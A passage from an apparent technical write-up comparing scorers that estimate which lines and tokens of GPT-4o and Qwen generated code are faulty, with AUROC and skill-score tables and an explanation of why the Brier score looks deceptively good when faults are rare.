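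They compared four kinds of scorer. One used token probabilities, taking the lowest in each line. Another generated five more programs and measured how often each token reappeared. A third asked the model to state a confidence for every line. The last was a probe on the hidden states of a Qwen model with either 0.5 or 7 billion parameters, which could also read code written by GPT-4o. These are the results for lines, with all benchmarks combined:

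| Scorer | GPT-4o: AUROC | GPT-4o: raw skill | GPT-4o: skill after Platt scaling | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: raw skill | Qwen: skill after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Five more programs | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
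| Probe, 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The probes did best, but they did much worse on benchmarks left out of their training. On those benchmarks, their skill score for GPT-4o's lines was at most 0.08 after Platt scaling. Gros and Devanbu attribute the drop to the lack of similar training data. Pooling the benchmarks probably also raised the combined scores, because the share of faulty code varies widely between benchmarks. We estimate that a forecast based only on which benchmark a token came from would have a pooled skill score of about 0.06, compared with the probes' 0.14 and 0.17 on GPT-4o's tokens.

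On RepoCod, the most realistic benchmark, comparing several programs worked best, with a skill of 0.19 for GPT-4o's lines after Platt scaling. Stated confidence had a skill of only 0.03 there. Its skill was 0.36 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but only 24 of GPT-4o's programs in that set contained labelled faults.

### Why rare faults make the Brier score look good

Most tokens are correct even in a program that fails. On HumanEval+, a typical repair of GPT-4o's code changed fewer than ten tokens, and most programs needed no repair. As with whole programs, a base rate this high makes a low Brier score easy to get, so Gros and Devanbu publish skill scores instead. The raw scores can be estimated from their counts, here for GPT-4o's tokens and the scorer that generates five more programs:

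| Benchmark | Faulty tokens | Brier score of stating the base rate | Brier score of the scorer | Raw skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 2% | 0.02 | 0.13 | −4.66 |
| MBPP+ | 17% | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28% | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.31 |
| RepoCod | 49% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The scorer's best Brier score is on HumanEval+, where its skill is by far the worst.

This happens because the Brier score averages the loss over all thresholds. If 2% of the tokens are faulty, accepting every token gives an average loss of at most 0.02 per token at any threshold. A useful scorer can therefore lower the Brier score only slightly, mainly through thresholds close to 1, where a missed fault is penalized many times more than an unnecessary check. Someone looking for a few wrong tokens in a long program cares about those thresholds, but the Brier score gives them little weight.
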